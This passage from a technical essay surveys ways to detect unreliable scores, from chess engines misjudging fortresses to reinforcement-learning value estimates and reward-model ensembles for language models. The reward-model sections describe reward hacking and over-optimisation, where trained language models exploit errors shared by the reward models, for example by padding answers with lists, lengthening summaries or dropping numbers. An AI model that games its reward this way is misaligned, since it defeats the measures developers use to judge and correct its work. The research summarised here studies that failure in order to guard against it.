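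2. One side leads by more than 3 pawns.
3. The score has risen by no more than half a pawn in the last 10 moves.

The third condition allows for some change because scores fluctuate a little even in a fortress. Tsvetkov excluded the middlegame because it offers too many pawn breakthroughs that a search could miss. He expected the rule to lower the engine's rating by up to half an Elo point. Another forum member recalled a similar change to Stockfish that gradually reduced the score after 30 moves without a capture or pawn move. It failed in testing, possibly because it applied to middlegames too.

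H. G. Muller objected that an engine should not need 10 moves to recognise such positions. Most have features that it could detect immediately, such as a trapped king or more than six interlocked pawns. It could then check more closely whether the stronger side can break through. Tsvetkov had already argued against this kind of proposal, on the grounds that there are too many types of fortress to describe them all in an evaluation function.

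Developers have had little incentive to solve the problem because fortresses seldom affect an engine's overall results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* makes this point about Stockfish, and thinks a version that handled fortresses would not be very hard to make but would be slightly weaker overall.

A small change to a fortress can make Stockfish score it wrongly. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tests Stockfish on variations of the Penrose position, in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. Black's queen and rooks are shut in, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. In one variation, with a single bishop and three extra black pawns on the same file, Stockfish correctly scored the position as a draw. When the researchers added a fourth pawn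 to that file, the position was still a draw, but Stockfish no longer scored it as one.

Neural networks trained on complete games can learn to recognise at least some fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a tournament game in which Leela had a losing position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish scored one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. For more than 100 moves, its score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent.

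A network of the type Leela uses, with 240 million parameters, scored the same position without any search. It gave the defender a 76.3 per cent chance of a draw and a 21.5 per cent chance of losing, and assigned the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent. Comparing the two engines' scores would have warned of an error here, but would not have shown which engine was right. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the network's strengths.

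Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in January 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. They attribute this to search improvements, including correction history, but give no figures. Correction history can help only if some searches return a lower score than the network does, for instance by reaching a draw by repetition.

### What a correct estimate should do

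A stable score does not trigger a volatility alarm, but it can be a warning sign in the fortress test. Whether stability suggests an error depends on how a correct score would behave, so a test needs an expected pattern of change as well as a threshold.

Part of that pattern follows from probability when the score is an estimated chance of winning. Suppose an engine gives 100 positions a 90 per cent chance of a win, and 90 of them are won with perfect play. As the search goes deeper, the scores of those 90 should rise towards 100 per cent and the other 10 should fall towards 0, while the average stays at 90. If one score stays at 90 however deep the search goes, the extra search has not found anything that decides the game.

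The flat-score test works less well near the top of the scale. A score of 99 per cent can rise by only one point, so a flat score and a rising one look almost the same. It would therefore have been little help against the cyclic attack, where KataGo's estimate was usually that high. Stockfish's scores have more room to rise. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied a score of +1 to the likelihood of winning instead of the value of a pawn, but a clearly won position can still score far higher than +1.

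Guid and Bratko tested their idea only in chess, but they suggest that in heuristic search generally, an option that looks promising may not be if its score stops rising. The idea should carry over best to tasks where the estimate measures progress towards a goal. If a delivery robot estimates that it is 10 minutes from its destination, then after 5 minutes of travel the estimate should be about 5. An estimate that stays stable at 10 would suggest that the robot is stuck.

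The trapezium rule, which estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips, gives a more exact pattern. For a smooth curve, doubling the number of strips usually cuts the error to about a quarter. For the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 strips gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.34375 and 0.3359375. Each change is exactly a quarter of the previous one, as expected when the estimates are approaching the true area of one third. Changes that shrank at a different rate would suggest an error in the program or a curve that is not smooth, even if they were very small.

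*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests chess engines on logical relations that correct scores must satisfy, and finds failures in Leela. For example, the score for the player to move should stay the same if one swaps the colours of all the pieces, turns the board around and gives the other side the move. This check does not require knowing the correct score. But it would miss the fortress with the locked pawns, because a material count gives the side with the queen the same 9 points whichever colour it plays.

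A reward model that scores essays has no comparable rule for how its scores should change with more computation. A good essay should keep its high score when the model evaluates it again, but so will a bad essay that the model consistently overrates. One could look for a pattern as Guid and Bratko did, by comparing how scores change in cases where the right answer is known, but the right answers for essays would have to come from a judge more reliable than the reward model.

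## Reinforcement-learning agents: comparing a value estimate with its own look-ahead

The Bellman equation fixes how the value of a state relates to the values of the states that follow, so an agent can check its value estimate for a state against its own look-ahead. Reward models for essays have no equivalent rule. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, used this check to flag value estimates that may be unreliable in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error.

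### What the Bellman equation requires

A more compact way to write the Bellman equation is

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and E is the average over the agent's possible actions and their possible results. If the discount is 0.9 and the next action earns 1 point and leads to a state worth 10, the current state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 points.

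The same rule applies to s′, so one can substitute it repeatedly. For k steps it becomes

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)]

A perfect value function gives the same number for every number of look-ahead steps k, but a learned one usually doesn't. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the one-step equation.

Because the equation compares averages, it also holds in dice games, and luck alone does not trigger a test based on it.

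### One value function, several estimates

Outside board games, an agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will do. Many agents therefore learn a model, a network that predicts the reward and next state for each action. Filos and colleagues unroll this model for each number of steps from 0 to k, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next. They score the last state of each unroll with the same value function and add the discounted rewards predicted along the way.

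This gives k + 1 estimates of the same value. Their standard deviation, which Filos and colleagues call model-value inconsistency, is the alarm signal. Here is an invented example with a discount of 0.9 and up to two steps:

| Steps | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 8.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 7.5 = 8.0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 0.8 |
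| Spread | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The value function gives both states 8 points, but the look-ahead supports only the first estimate. In chess terms, the zero-step estimate is the static score and the others are scores after a search. Tan and Medina's filter for Chinese chess made the same comparison.

When the two estimates differ, a chess engine can use the searched score because it knows the rules. An agent's model comes from the same limited experience as its value function, so the look-ahead may be wrong. Filos and colleagues saw this with VPN, an agent that plans with a learned model, on five simplified Atari games. In Breakout, agents scored 4.2 using only the five-step estimate, 13.8 using the one-step estimate, and 22.0 using the average of all the estimates. The five-step estimate did worst in all five games. Extending the search, the standard response in chess, can therefore make a learned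 estimate worse.

An agent that already has a model and a value function can run the test without extra networks, using about as much compute as ordinary planning. With Muesli, a DeepMind agent whose model predicts average rewards and values, a single sampled sequence of actions gave nearly the same spread as 100 sequences.

### Does the spread rise in unfamiliar states?

Filos and colleagues first tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid with no rewards, where the correct value of every cell is zero. They had an agent take 500 random steps, then removed every transition into or out of the top-left corner from its data. The agent's value estimates and its model both started out random, and training could not correct either one for the corner.

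The spread was higher in the corner than in the cells the agent had visited. With longer look-aheads, the signal diffused across the grid until it closely resembled the disagreement between separately trained value functions. Filos and colleagues judged this by eye from a single run.

Their larger test used five games from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. They trained Muesli on each game for 100 million frames and varied the number of training levels. With a five-step look-ahead, the spread was always low on the training levels and higher on unseen levels. As the number of training levels rose, the spread on unseen levels fell and the agent's scores on them improved.

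These results show that the spread tracks unfamiliarity. But they are averages over many states, so they do not show whether the spread is highest in the states where the value estimate is furthest off.

Filos and colleagues also used a modified Muesli agent, adding fixed random networks to its reward and value predictions to make them vary more in unvisited states. Training teaches the rest of the network to cancel the random output in familiar states but not in unfamiliar ones. An unmodified agent might therefore give a weaker signal.

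### Avoiding the signal or seeking it

An agent can use the spread to stay out of unfamiliar places. In the grid, a random move had a 10 per cent chance of replacing the agent's chosen move during training. Filos and colleagues raised that chance to 50 per cent after training. A policy that always took the action with the smallest spread was still less likely than a random policy to reach the unvisited corner. The grid had no hazards, so the experiment did not test whether avoiding the corner prevents harm.

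An agent can also head for places where the spread is high, because it has most to learn there. Filos and colleagues tried this with Dreamer, an agent that learns mostly from sequences its model imagines. The task was to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, and they made it harder by setting every reward below a threshold to zero. Scores are out of 1,000:

| Agent | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
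|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 570 | 80 |
| Dreamer, planning with the average estimate | 690 | 210 |
| Dreamer, planning with the average plus the spread | 1,000 | 330 |
| The same, with the spread taken from separate value functions | 980 | 280 |

Each figure is an average of three runs, so the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The gap between ordinary Dreamer and the agents that sought disagreement is much larger.

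Other work uses disagreement in both ways. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes Plan2Explore, which rewards an agent for reaching states where several models disagree, and MOReL, which ends an imagined sequence when it leaves the data. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) plans exploration using the variance between futures that one model generates from different random noise.

Methods also differ in how they handle unreliable predictions. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ends an imagined sequence when disagreement among five prediction heads passes a fixed threshold. *WIMLE* (2026) keeps the uncertain steps but gives them less weight in training. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) steers a controller away from situations outside its model's training data.

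A measure of uncertainty therefore does not determine how an agent should respond to it. An agent training in a simulator can learn by exploring an unfamiliar state, but a robot near a staircase may need to stop. In none of these methods does the agent defer to another judge.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

If the model and the value function are both accurate, all the estimates agree, apart from sampling noise. A spread too large to be noise therefore means that at least one of the two is wrong. A small spread, however, doesn't show that both are right. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how far consistent estimates can be from the true values, even when the look-ahead is exact.

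A state's value error is its estimated value minus its true value. The state's Bellman error equals this value error minus γ times the average value error of the next state, so errors in the same direction largely cancel.

Suppose the discount is 0.99 and every value is 10 points too high. The value estimate then differs from its one-step look-ahead by 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, and from its five-step look-ahead by 10 − 0.99⁵ × 10, or about 0.49. The standard deviation of the six estimates, which look ahead zero to five steps, is only 0.17, so an alarm based on it would have to be extremely sensitive to detect the 10-point error.

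Now suppose each value is instead 1 point too high or too low at random. The errors of the possible next states average out to zero, so the typical one-step mismatch is 1. By this measure, the value function with errors of 1 looks ten times worse than the one with errors of 10.

Adding 10 to every value does not change which action looks best, but it matters if the agent compares a value with an external standard, such as a threshold for asking for help.

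An overestimate confined to one region would also affect the agent's choices by drawing it there. Suppose values are 10 points too high inside the region and correct outside it, and the discount factor is 0.99. The mismatch is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points one step before the agent enters, but only 0.1 once it is well inside. The alarm would go off at the border and then stop while the agent stayed in the overrated region. KataGo's score in the cyclic attack was similarly steady until the search could reach the capture.

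Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the Bellman error gives limited information about the value error. If the average size of the Bellman error is 1 and the discount is 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. For any task, they also construct two value functions, one of which has a smaller Bellman error but a larger value error than the other in every state.

Missing data make the problem worse. Take two states, A and B, with no rewards, so that both have a true value of zero. The agent's only experience is one step from A to B. If it values A at 99 and B at 100, the equation holds exactly, since 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100. The agent has no data on what follows B, so nothing in its experience contradicts the value it gives B.

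Fujimoto and colleagues then tested two training methods on simulated robots, using a fixed expert policy whose true values they could measure. Residual minimisation adjusts the value function directly to reduce the Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation computes the right-hand side of the equation, holds it fixed while training the value function to match it, and then repeats the process. These are the results for HalfCheetah, a running robot, when the policy that collected the data was a more or less noisy copy of the expert:

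| Noise | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

Bellman errors are given as mean squares, and value errors as fractions of the average true value. In the last row, residual minimisation's Bellman error is about 1,600 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error is twice as large.

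Their results were more favourable to the alarm among value functions trained by the same method, where the two errors were strongly correlated, provided the data came from the expert policy itself. Filos and colleagues' test compares states within a single agent, so differences between training methods do not affect it. However, the correlation is between errors averaged over each value function, and an alarm has to pick out individual states.

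### Training that removes the disagreement

Developers may also have good reasons to remove the signal through training. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes training a model and a value function to agree with each other on imagined sequences, while also fitting both to real experience. One version of the method made learning more efficient in Atari games, Go and the puzzle game Sokoban.

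They warn that another version, which adjusts both sides of the equation at once, could more easily end up predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere. These predictions agree perfectly, so the spread would be zero in every state. Ruling out this kind of solution requires training on real rewards.

Dreamer learns its value function only from its model's imagined sequences. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is safe, the value function will learn to rate that route highly, and the two will agree. Some of the signal survives this training, since seeking the spread helped Dreamer explore. But the remaining disagreement shows where training has not yet made the model and value function consistent, which may not be where they are wrong.

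### Looking further ahead

A longer look-ahead would expose more of a constant error. With a discount of 0.99, half of the 10-point error would show up after 69 steps and nine tenths after 230. This works only if the model stays accurate over that many steps.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested how models of the type Dreamer uses behave in long unrolls. These models compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state changes. The researchers trained them on four simulated movement tasks, with five runs per task, and unrolled each model for 50 steps. They then took the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted and actual body positions. They also trained five separate predictors on the internal states and measured how much their predictions differed.

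When an unroll started in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, even as the predicted body positions drifted further from the real ones. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model pulling its predictions towards familiar states, whether or not the real robot would end up there. The model also systematically overestimated rewards, probably because the states familiar to a well-trained agent are mostly ones where it does well.

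Unlike models that work from images, models that work directly with positions and speeds made unstable predictions in unfamiliar situations. Their disagreement also rose there, as it must for an alarm based on it to work.

Berger and colleagues measured disagreement between predictors, not the spread of value estimates, but the drift would probably affect both. If a long unroll returns to a familiar and rewarding situation, the value function will score it highly, and that score could match an overestimate made at the start of the unroll.

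### Asking several networks

Another option is an ensemble of value functions, which researchers also use with reward models. It can reveal a constant error only if its members are wrong by different amounts. Filos and colleagues compared an ensemble of five value outputs with their own spread measure in a single run on Procgen. The two behaved similarly and neither was clearly better, but the ensemble needs more parameters.

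Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, tested 17 measures of uncertainty on four agents' models, but not the spread of value estimates. In one experiment they trained agents in a maze, then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. A good measure should give higher uncertainty to views of the new room than to familiar ones. For the third version of Dreamer, an ensemble of separately trained models did so in only 21 per cent of comparisons between a new view and a familiar one, where chance would give 50. The walls looked familiar, so the models made confident predictions about the new room. Results varied between agents, and on one of the four a different ensemble reached 83 per cent.

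Their own method, LucidWM, trains the model to keep a running total of evidence for each prediction. Training pushes this total towards zero unless real experience supports it. In their worked example, the doubt is 2 ÷ (2 + S), where S is the evidence, so it falls from 0.5 at S = 2 to 0.01 at S = 198. LucidWM gave higher uncertainty to the new room in 77 to 96 per cent of comparisons, depending on the agent.

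It also accumulates doubt over the steps of a look-ahead. Trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt, and trust in a sequence is the product of the trust in each step. Ten steps with a trust of 0.9 each give the sequence a trust of about 0.35, and the agent discounts later rewards accordingly.

Wen and colleagues repainted part of a dead end without moving any walls, and made the agent turn around and choose again whenever the doubt stayed above a threshold for three frames. The agent reached its goal in 190 steps. Without this rule, it circled in the repainted room and took 362 steps. These figures come from one pair of runs, but over two altered mazes, 143 of the 145 turns happened inside a changed room. The agent had no other evaluator to defer to, so after turning it went back to following its own policy.

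### Carrying uncertainty through a search tree

An agent that plans with a search tree has uncertain values at many leaves and must combine them. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extend AlphaZero's search so that it passes up uncertainties along with values. For one line of play, the variance is

variance = Σ γ²ʲ × variance of reward j + γ²ᵀ × variance of the leaf's value

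where j counts steps from 0 and T is the number of steps to the leaf. If the rewards are known, the leaf is two steps away, its value has a variance of 4 and the discount is 0.9, the line's variance is 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.6.

When many lines pass through the same move, the search averages their standard deviations. If 100 lines each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the move's average value also gets a standard deviation of 0.3. Treating the errors as independent would reduce it to 0.03. That would be far too optimistic, because all the values come from the same network and may share an error, as KataGo's did for rings.

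The search then prefers moves with a high q + βσ, where q is the average value, σ is the combined uncertainty, and a positive β makes the search explore. Oren and colleagues tested this on writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, where the agent gets a reward only for a correct program. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. The shortest program they knew of had six steps, which implies a search through about 16 million possibilities. Their agent found a solution in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero.

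Another test used Deep Sea, a grid in which a single path leads to the reward and each step along it carries a small penalty. Ordinary AlphaZero almost never found the reward. The new search found it in fewer attempts than an agent that used uncertainty to choose its actions but not in its search.

A negative β would make the search cautious. Oren and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. Their method also assumes that the estimates are right on average, so it cannot account for a constant error.

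KataGo's error head learns to estimate the uncertainty at the leaves from later searches, whereas Oren and colleagues mostly estimate it from how new a state is, using visit counts or random network distillation. In random network distillation, one network learns to imitate a fixed random network, and a poor imitation suggests that the state is new.

The bachelor's thesis *Exploration When Everything Looks New* (Vadocz, 2024) applied the search to the board game Tak. Despite extensive tuning, random network distillation could not distinguish seen positions from unseen ones. When positions were counted exactly, almost every position was new after a few moves, so an agent that deferred on new positions would hand over most of the game. The search reached a larger share of new positions, but the agents did not become stronger, though there were only one to three runs of each.

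### Checking against real outcomes

A constant error does show up in the rewards the agent receives. If the agent repeatedly expects 50 points and earns about 40, its values are too high, however well they agree with one another. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the full error is the discounted sum of the small mismatches along the agent's future path. With the mismatch of 0.1 at every step, that sum is 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 10.

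The agent has to keep the sign of each mismatch, as Stockfish's correction history does, because a standard deviation discards it. It also needs data from its own policy for every state that matters. If any of those states is missing from the data, the equation can again hold exactly even though the values are wrong.

Real outcomes come too late to warn the agent before it acts. Developers can collect them in advance in a simulator, as Berger and colleagues did, and use them to learn how large the value error tends to be at each level of spread. They could then set an alarm threshold for the kinds of states in the simulator, but a systematic overestimate in another kind of state could still produce almost no spread.

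## Reward models: disagreement as a warning

Developers can run a robot in a simulator and compare its value estimates with the rewards it earned. A reward model that scores essays or chat answers has no such outcome to check against, and no game tree to search. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that its score is unreliable, mainly disagreement among several reward models. Disagreement reveals some errors, but a language model trained to earn high scores can still exploit errors that all the reward models share.

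### Why high scores become less reliable

Training adjusts the reward model's score r to make the judges' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For prompts x with preferred answers y⁺ and rejected answers y⁻, it minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower.

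Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to maximise

average score − β × KL

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Best-of-n sampling also moves the answers, by a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for 2 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

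Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. With only this kind of error, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average. But optimisation also leads to answers unlike any in the fixed set of comparisons the reward model learned from, and its errors on those answers can be much larger.

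In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them, and optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

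- best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 1.25, or about 12 samples, and falls to zero at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

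Larger proxies and more training comparisons both led to better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments did not produce an explicit law for the number of comparisons.

The proxy's score keeps rising during the decline, so it gives no warning. Guid and Bratko's fortress test would not detect the decline either, because it flags scores that stay flat.

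### Combining several reward models

One way to get a warning is to compare the score with those of other reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here are three invented answers, with a multiple of 0.5:

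| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, but four models overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one. The two cautious rules correct this, but all three rules still put the third answer first.

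Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. In some runs they mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons, because human judges often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to some when the labels were noisy.

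In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the final gold score was noticeably worse.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

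combined score = −c log(average of e^(−r/c))

A large c gives nearly the mean, and a small c gives nearly the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. If all the scores are equal, the formula returns that score for every c, so making the rule more or less cautious cannot reveal a shared error.

### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested more varied ensembles on human data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, then turned each into five reward models per task. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was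 best.

Disagreement increased during reinforcement learning, as the answers moved away from the training data. This supports premise 2, that estimates become volatile when they leave the region where they are reliable.

More varied ensembles also chose better summaries. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
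|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The judge for these figures was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the errors. The reinforcement-learning experiments showed more over-optimisation when the judge was PaLM 2, a separate language model.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. They found five kinds that even the most varied ensembles did not prevent. In the chat task, about 8 per cent of the answers in the human data contained lists, but about half of the model's answers did after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter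 and left out numbers.

In the human data, the preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Every member of an ensemble can learn that longer is better and keep raising its score for summaries longer than any the judges saw. The members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Coste and colleagues' labels came from a network rather than people, which may partly explain why their ensembles did so well.

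Disagreement can also cause false alarms. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 5 and 3, and another scores them 1 and −1. Both score the first answer 2 points higher than the second, but their scores for the first answer differ by 4. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports how well disagreement between two reward models tracked a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from an adversary, a language model trained to cause disagreement. The stronger correlation partly reflects the adversary's training, which gave higher rewards for answers that the second reward model scored low. Still, the results suggest that disagreement is useful for finding extreme cases but nearly useless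 for ranking ordinary answers.

### Rewording the answer

A single reward model can also be tested for volatility by changing the wording of its input but not the meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces, to a standard set of comparisons. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and in some cases did worse than chance.

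In the original maths problems, every correct solution gave its answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, which showed that it had been using the format as a shortcut. A paraphrase that kept the formats would not have exposed this. As with the rings in Go, the researchers had to suspect the error before they could choose the change that revealed it.

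Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, the changes reduced its accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for an ordinary model. But it was less accurate on the original questions, at 66.4 per cent compared with the ordinary model's 70.6. Training for stability can therefore make the volatility test flag fewer scores without making the scores more accurate.

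The same problem occurs with models that judge robots from video. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that one kind of rewording made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switch between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Dedicated reward models were much more stable, but the paper warns that a model can be stable under paraphrase and still systematically wrong. For flips to work as a warning, the judgments that flip need to be the ones the model originally got wrong, and neither experiment tested this.

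### Scores for each step of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. Researchers often interpret the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the right answer, which makes the reward model a value function. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it is meant to score partial work, so changes in its score from step to step are informative.

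In two worked examples from *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the proposed model's score drops at the first wrong step and stays low. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a similar idea on school maths problems, and the sharpest drop in reward locates the error better than chance.

Such a drop can happen even when the score is reliable. A language model chooses its steps partly at random, so an accurate score should fall after a bad step, just as a backgammon player's chances fall after a bad roll. The drop is still a reason to go back and try another step.

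The absence of a drop is weak evidence too. In one example from *R-PRM* (2025), a solution skipped the number 19, which it should have checked, and went straight to 23. Two strong process reward models scored the faulty step 0.99 and 0.86, so comparing them would have raised little suspicion. A model that wrote out its reasoning before scoring gave the step 0.05.

Step scores can also determine how much more computation to use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

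N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

A 90 per cent chance of at least one correct answer takes 4 attempts if p, the chance that each attempt is correct, is 0.5, and 22 if p is 0.1. If the model estimates p as 0.5 when it is really 0.1, the program stops after 4 attempts and has only a 34 per cent chance of having found a correct answer.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that leading process reward models often overestimate p, especially on hard problems and with weaker language models. They measured the true success rate by completing each partial solution many times, then trained the reward model to predict a range. The low end of the range is the 10th percentile, and training penalises overestimating it nine times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. Using this low estimate to set N reduced computation while maintaining accuracy.

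*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a model to predict how reliable each step score is, much like KataGo's error head. Using this prediction to allocate computation reduced the text generated by up to 34 per cent and improved accuracy, compared with always generating 16 solutions.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A program can get the score from a better judge instead of computing more. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model for most comparisons and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers.

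Their reward model reads both answers together and predicts which is better. This avoids the false disagreement between models that use different scales. They trained it on 6,766 human comparisons and measured its uncertainty as

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of features the network computes from the prompt and the two answers, Σ is a matrix that shrinks where the training data contain many similar comparisons, and λ is a scaling factor. With a single feature equal to 1 and λ = 1, an unfamiliar comparison might have Σ = 1, which gives an uncertainty of 1.41, while a familiar one might have Σ = 0.01, which gives 1.005.

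The program keeps the reward model's verdict if u is at or below a threshold, such as 1.35, and otherwise asks the judge. A near tie does not trigger deferral by itself, since two answers may simply be about equally good. Xu and colleagues compared this rule with sending the same number of comparisons at random:

| Test set | Share sent | None sent | Random | Most uncertain | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
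| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The last four columns show accuracy. The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, but the rule was still more efficient than random routing. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2 per cent accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 per cent.

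The benefit depended on how much better the judge was than the reward model. On RM-Bench's maths problems, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 95.7 per cent and the reward model scored 59.5. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the judge did slightly worse than the reward model, scoring 95.5 per cent against 95.8.

Xu and colleagues also used the combined scores to train a language model. Sending 18.3 per cent of comparisons to the judge raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 28.1 to 29.8 per cent. Sending a similar share chosen at random gave 28.5 per cent. These differences are small, and on another benchmark random selection did slightly better at one threshold.

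Other uncertainty signals can be much less effective. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), routing comparisons with a small gap between the scores captured 5 per cent of the possible gain. Asking the judge for a range around each score and routing the comparisons with the widest ranges captured 26 per cent, and scoring each answer repeatedly did about as well.

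A judge's stated confidence can also be misleading. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tests a language model on dice with known probabilities. The model's stated confidence in its estimate was almost total when it had no information, and almost zero when its only information was that the dice were weighted.

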